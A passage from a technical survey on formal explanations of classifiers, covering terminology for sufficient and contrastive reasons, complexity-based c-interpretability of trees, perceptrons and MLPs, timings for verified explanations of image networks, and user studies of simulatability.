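| Sufficient reason, minimal or not | weak abductive explanation; certificate |
| Subset-minimal sufficient reason | abductive explanation (AXp); prime implicant explanation (PI-explanation) |
| Smallest sufficient reason | minimum sufficient reason; cardinally minimal sufficient reason |
| Checking a sufficient reason | implicant test |
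| Subset-minimal contrastive reason | contrastive explanation (CXp); necessary reason |
| Minimum change required | robustness; distance to the nearest counterfactual |
| Redundant feature | irrelevant feature |
| δ-sufficient reason | δ-relevant set |

In the theory of Boolean functions, a sufficient reason is usually called a "certificate". The reviewer who pointed this out warned that having two names for the same concept often holds back research, and mentioned the sensitivity theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. The sensitivity of a function at an instance is the number of necessary features, meaning features whose change alone reverses the output. Together with older bounds, the theorem implies that if no instance has more than s necessary features, every decision has a sufficient reason with at most s⁵ features. The theorem connects two rows of the table, but someone who searches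 only for "sufficient reason" would be unlikely to find it.

One reviewer suggested proving the Σ2 result for MLPs by reduction from the shortest implicant problem for formulas, which is also Σ2-complete. This proof would need a further step, because an implicant may give variables any values, whereas a sufficient reason for a decision can only use the values in the instance.

Bassan and colleagues similarly distinguish global sufficient reasons from what others call "absolute" ones. An absolute reason is a partial input that guarantees a label, without reference to any particular instance. For a positive output of f, x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 form a smallest absolute reason, but a global sufficient reason needs all four features.

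### Definitions that seem to conflict

Audemard and colleagues find "minimum-cardinality explanations" for decision trees in polynomial time, while the table lists the smallest sufficient reason for trees as NP-complete. These results are compatible because a minimum-cardinality explanation is a complete input with as few ones as possible.

The difference between a minimum-cardinality explanation and a smallest sufficient reason is easy to miss in the hollyhock example. The minimum-cardinality explanation of (1,1,1,1) is (1,1,0,0), and its ones mark the smallest sufficient reason, {1,2}. The two always match for positive decisions of a monotonic classifier, because if the decision stays positive with all the open features set to 0, it stays positive for every other setting of them. A smallest sufficient reason for a positive decision is therefore easy to find for a tree that computes a monotonic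 function.

The tree that encoded a dominating-set problem with vertices a, b, c and d is not monotonic. For its all-ones input, the minimum-cardinality explanation keeps only c at 1. But {c} is not a sufficient reason, because the tree outputs 0 when c and d are 1 and a is 0. The smallest sufficient reasons for this input are {a,c} and {a,d}.

"Feature redundancy" also has more than one meaning. Bassan and colleagues use the term for a single decision and put a "G" in front of it for the global version. *Additive Models Explained* uses the term without the "G" for the global property, so its results don't belong in the redundancy row above.

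Audemard and colleagues define a feature as irrelevant for a class if changing it never takes an instance out of that class. With binary features and two labels, this is the same as global redundancy. If changing a feature turns some positive instance into a negative one, changing it back does the reverse, so the feature is relevant for both classes. Audemard and colleagues call the query NP-hard, while Bassan and colleagues call global redundancy coNP-complete for MLPs. These results are also consistent, because Audemard and colleagues allow looser reductions, which can reverse a method's answer.

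Bassan and colleagues' paper uses "locally minimal" to mean subset-minimal, but in work on δ-sufficient reasons the term refers to the weaker condition that no single feature can be removed.

Barceló and colleagues count the completions labeled 1, whereas Bassan and colleagues take the share of completions that keep the instance's label. If we fix only x1 in the negative instance (1,0,1,0), 5 of the 8 completions are labeled 1, so the count is 5 and the share is 3/8. We can compute either from the other with a subtraction and a division or multiplication, so the two problems have the same complexity.

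For models that predict numbers, Marques-Silva replaces "the same label" with "a prediction within δ of the original", where δ is a tolerance, not a probability. The choice of tolerance can change the explanation. In his example, a regression tree predicts 1/2 for the input (1,1,2). Fixing the first feature guarantees exactly 1/2, while fixing only the third allows both 0 and 1/2. With a tolerance of 0, the only subset-minimal reason is {1}. He sets the tolerance to 1/2 and reports only {1}, but under his definition, 0 is then similar to 1/2, so {3} is also a sufficient reason.

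## Does a lower complexity class mean a more interpretable model?

Barceló and colleagues call one class of models *strictly more c-interpretable* than another with respect to a query if the query is in a complexity class K1 for the first and hard for a complexity class K2 for the second, where K1 is strictly contained in K2. For example, finding a smallest sufficient reason is in NP for FBDDs and Σ2-hard for MLPs, so FBDDs are strictly more c-interpretable than MLPs with respect to this query, assuming that NP and Σ2 differ.

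Three theorems compare the model classes in pairs. Each cell names the more c-interpretable class:

| Pair | Minimum change required | Smallest sufficient reason | Completion count |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBDDs and MLPs | FBDDs | FBDDs | FBDDs |
| Perceptrons and MLPs | perceptrons | perceptrons | tie |
| FBDDs and perceptrons | tie | perceptrons | FBDDs |

For checking a sufficient reason, FBDDs and perceptrons tie, and both beat MLPs.

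Barceló and colleagues take these results as theoretical evidence for the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. That inference needs four premises:

1. A model is interpretable to the extent that we can answer questions about its decisions.
2. The chosen queries are the right questions.
3. Worst-case cost is the right measure of how hard a question is.
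4. Comparing models of equal description size is fair.

### Answering questions and understanding a model

One of the conference's reviewers objected that Barceló and colleagues link interpretability to complexity by definition, without analysing whether the link is adequate. The reviewer considered interpretability inherently subjective and suggested looking for a correlation from a more neutral starting point. In the published paper, Barceló and colleagues similarly describe their aim as studying how a formal notion correlates with common beliefs about a subjective one. They state that theirs is not the definitive notion of interpretability.

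The correlation between complexity class and interpretability is weaker evidence than it looks, because any query about a function's outputs had to be at least as easy for perceptrons and FBDDs as for MLPs. Every perceptron is an MLP, and we can convert every FBDD into an equivalent MLP in polynomial time, so a fast method for MLPs would also work for the other two classes.

Decision lists are a better test because people find them readable even though they can express any Boolean function. Checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for both decision lists and MLPs, so a decision list is no more c-interpretable than an MLP for this query, although most people would call it more interpretable. Several queries are also intractable for additive models, which practitioners call interpretable too.

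The common belief may have more to do with how easily a person can work out a model's output by hand. A tree of depth ten takes at most ten comparisons, a perceptron with ten binary features takes at most ten additions, and a decision list only requires reading the rules in order. Doing the same for a network with 400,000 weights is impractical. Complexity classes don't capture this difference, since a computer can evaluate all of these models in polynomial time. Size also matters more than model class for evaluation by hand, because a perceptron with 10,000 features is harder to work through than a network with three hidden units.

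### The choice of query

The definition compares models on one query at a time, so a ranking based on some queries may not hold for others. FBDDs have lower complexity than MLPs on every query that Barceló and colleagues studied, but the same complexity on necessity, which takes only two evaluations of any model to check. Finding the smallest global sufficient reason is coNP-complete for both perceptrons and MLPs.

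Small changes to a query matter too. Another reviewer asked why a sufficient reason must be of the smallest possible size. Finding any subset-minimal reason takes polynomial time for both FBDDs and perceptrons, so perceptrons no longer have an advantage under that definition.

The same reviewer gave the example of a monotone DNF, a DNF without negations, which people could regard as easy to interpret. We can write the running example this way, as (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3 AND x4). A person reads the same formula whether the decision is positive or negative, but the difficulty of finding a smallest sufficient reason differs. For a positive decision, the reason is a shortest term that is true. For a negative decision, we have to fix as few features as possible so that every term contains a fixed 0. This is the hitting-set problem again, so it is NP-hard.

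The type of input can also change the comparison. Among additive models, spline and neural-network models are equally c-interpretable when each feature has a few possible values, but spline models are strictly more c-interpretable for several queries when the values are real. Bassan and colleagues also show in *Additive Models Explained* that, for spline models, checking whether a feature is redundant for every input is coNP-complete when features take values from small sets, but takes polynomial time when the values are real. Because the spline curves are continuous, the total score of the other features takes every value between its minimum and maximum, which leaves no gaps in which to encode a subset-sum problem.

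Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison depends on the chosen queries. They leave open what they call the challenging problem of finding a more robust notion of interpretability that doesn't rely on specific queries. The results are still useful to someone who knows which question they will ask. A lender who has to tell applicants what to change can choose either a tree or a perceptron. An auditor who needs exact shares of positive decisions is better off with a tree.

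### Worst cases and trained networks

The hardness proofs for MLPs use networks that encode formulas or graphs, and training may never produce similar networks. Experiments show that exact explanations often require a lot of computation for trained networks too.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) computes subset-minimal sufficient reasons for three image classifiers. The table gives the average time per image, first with the deletion algorithm on the full network and then with the paper's faster method. The weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes listed in the paper.

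| Images | Weights | Pixels | Full network | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.4 million | 784 | 208 s | 122 s |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 4.2 million | 1,024 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.6 million | 1,024 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

The traffic-sign network took longest, at about six and a half hours per image on the full network. It has only a seventh as many weights as the CIFAR-10 network, so size alone is a poor predictor of difficulty.

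The faster method merges neurons that behave similarly, which gives a smaller network whose output is a range that always contains the original network's output. If the lowest score for the predicted class is at least as high as the highest score for every other class, the set of pixels is sufficient for the original network too. If the check fails, the method looks for a counterexample that also works on the original network. If it finds none, it splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at each step.

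With time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds for the three datasets, the explanations contained 204, 308 and 231 pixels on average. Running the deletion algorithm on the full network left 409, 449 and 502 pixels. Anchor, the sampling tool, took about a second or less per image, but only 25%, 3% and 17% of its explanations were sufficient.

These are "robust" sufficient reasons, which only have to withstand small changes. Bassan and colleagues let each open pixel change by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), that is at most 1% of the range. If the open pixels could take any value, the sets would generally have to be larger.

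De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested a wider range of network sizes. Their method reuses work from one check to the next, and looks for counterexamples close to the most promising input found so far. On MNIST, it gave these averages:

| ReLU units | Largest pixel change | Images tested | Time | Pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
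| 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 21 s | 71 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 48 s | 83 |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 613 s | 255 |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 4,447 s | 457 |

The largest network has more than 10,000 times as many units as the smallest, but the method took only about 200 times as long. That ratio understates the difficulty, because on the two larger networks every check stopped after 60 seconds, even if it had no answer. Of the 457 pixels in the last row, 249 are included only because their checks were inconclusive. For the other 207, the method found a change that reverses the decision.

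De Palma and colleagues had to change the definition of an explanation to get even this far. Usually, a pixel whose check runs out of time stays fixed during all later checks. They let such pixels vary, so the search can consider more possible counterexamples. Under the usual definition, explanations for the largest network on CIFAR-10 took more than seven hours per image and contained 731 of 1,024 pixels. The search found no counterexamples, so it could not confirm that any of those pixels was needed. The two larger networks had also been trained in a way intended to make robustness proofs possible, so ordinary networks of that size may be harder still to explain.

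Another approach gives up minimality. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) computes a linear upper bound on how far each rival class's score can exceed the predicted class's score. Because the bound is linear, the effects of the pixels add up as they do in a perceptron, so the method can release a batch of pixels at once if their combined effect is small enough. Testing the pixels separately would not justify this, because changing two pixels together can reverse a decision even if changing either one alone does not.

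With a single rival class, the largest batch consists of the pixels with the smallest effects. With several rival classes, choosing the largest batch is a knapsack problem with one limit per rival. The resulting set is always sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary pixels, and if the bound is too loose, the method can't release any pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues report smaller explanations and shorter run times than the previous best method. They also explain decisions of a ResNet, a deep network with shortcuts between layers, on CIFAR-10, where they say exact methods become intractable.

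A hardness result by itself doesn't show how difficult it is to explain the models in use. Trained networks are hard to explain exactly, as the theorems suggest. However, tree ensembles have the same entries as MLPs in the combined table, and solvers usually explain a forest of 100 trees in about a second.

### Models of the same size

The definition compares trees and networks of equal size, which may compute very different functions. For the same function, a tree can be exponentially larger, as it is for parity. If z is the number of features that are 1, a network can compute the parity of n features as

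z − 2·max(0, z − 1) + 2·max(0, z − 2) − …,

with n hidden units in a single layer. For 30 features, this takes 30 hidden units, while a decision tree needs more than a billion leaves. An algorithm that runs in linear time on the tree then takes about as long as trying every input on the network.

A perceptron can also be much smaller than an equivalent decision tree. For example, a perceptron with 100 binary features might output 1 when at least half of them are 1. Knowing fewer than 50 of the features is never enough to determine its output, so every path in an equivalent tree tests at least 50 features. The tree therefore has at least 2⁵⁰ leaves.

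Converting a tree to a network avoids this problem because the network is at most polynomially larger. A method for MLPs therefore also has to handle functions that no small tree or perceptron can compute.

The definition is defensible because people usually ask about a model they already have, and the time to answer depends on the size of that model. If a small tree predicts as well as a network, it doesn't matter that other functions need enormous trees. The comparison is less helpful for choosing a model class before training, because we would need to know how large a tree and a network must be to reach similar accuracy on the data, and the theorems don't address this.

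Converting a model can be worthwhile even when the result is large. Darwiche and Ji's compiled decision graph has 3.7 million nodes, far fewer than the 70 trillion inputs it covers.

### Explanations that people can use

A fast algorithm can still return an answer that is too long to use. Sorting almost instantly finds a smallest sufficient reason for the 1,000-feature perceptron described earlier, but that reason contains 251 features. De Palma and colleagues describe one of the standard explanations they computed for image classifiers as "too large to be meaningful".

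One reply is to include a length limit in the query. For a perceptron, we can check in polynomial time whether a decision has a sufficient reason with at most nine features. If it doesn't, we at least know that the decision has no short explanation of this kind. δ-sufficient reasons, which allow exceptions, can be shorter but are often harder to compute.

Short explanations can also be unhelpful if they mention only exact values. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, acknowledge that people may fail to relate to formal explanations, and propose giving a range of values for each feature. In the grading rule described earlier, a final score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with marks of 5 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B, and the quiz and project marks alone guarantee it. The "inflated" explanation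 replaces those two marks with ranges: any quiz mark up to 6.6 combined with any project mark from 7 to 8.8 guarantees the same grade. Izza and colleagues report that finding these ranges doesn't take much more computation than finding the original explanation.

Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps them. A common test is simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reports a user study with two such tasks, predicting the model's output (forward prediction) and working out how a change to the input would affect it (counterfactual simulation).

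The explanations were feature attributions, which give each feature a weight, and they varied in properties such as sparsity and robustness. On the forward task without time pressure, only the top-performing participants did as well as expected with sparse and faithful explanations. On the counterfactual task, only the top performers did as well as expected with sparse explanations and with those that were both sparse and robust.

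Some participants misused or ignored the explanations. Three multiplied the weights by the inputs, added the products and compared the sum with a threshold, which is a reasonable way to predict an output, but they had a different task. Nine ignored the explanations and looked only at the largest or smallest input values. In the counterfactual task, participants with robust explanations succeeded with strategies that didn't use the explanations.

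The results show that a person can have a correct explanation and still not benefit from it, which weakens the premise that being able to answer questions about a model makes it interpretable. But they are only indirect evidence about sufficient reasons. People might find a sufficient reason easier to use than a list of weights, because it guarantees an output without any arithmetic. However, the guarantee doesn't cover inputs that differ on the fixed features, so a sufficient reason might help less with counterfactual questions.
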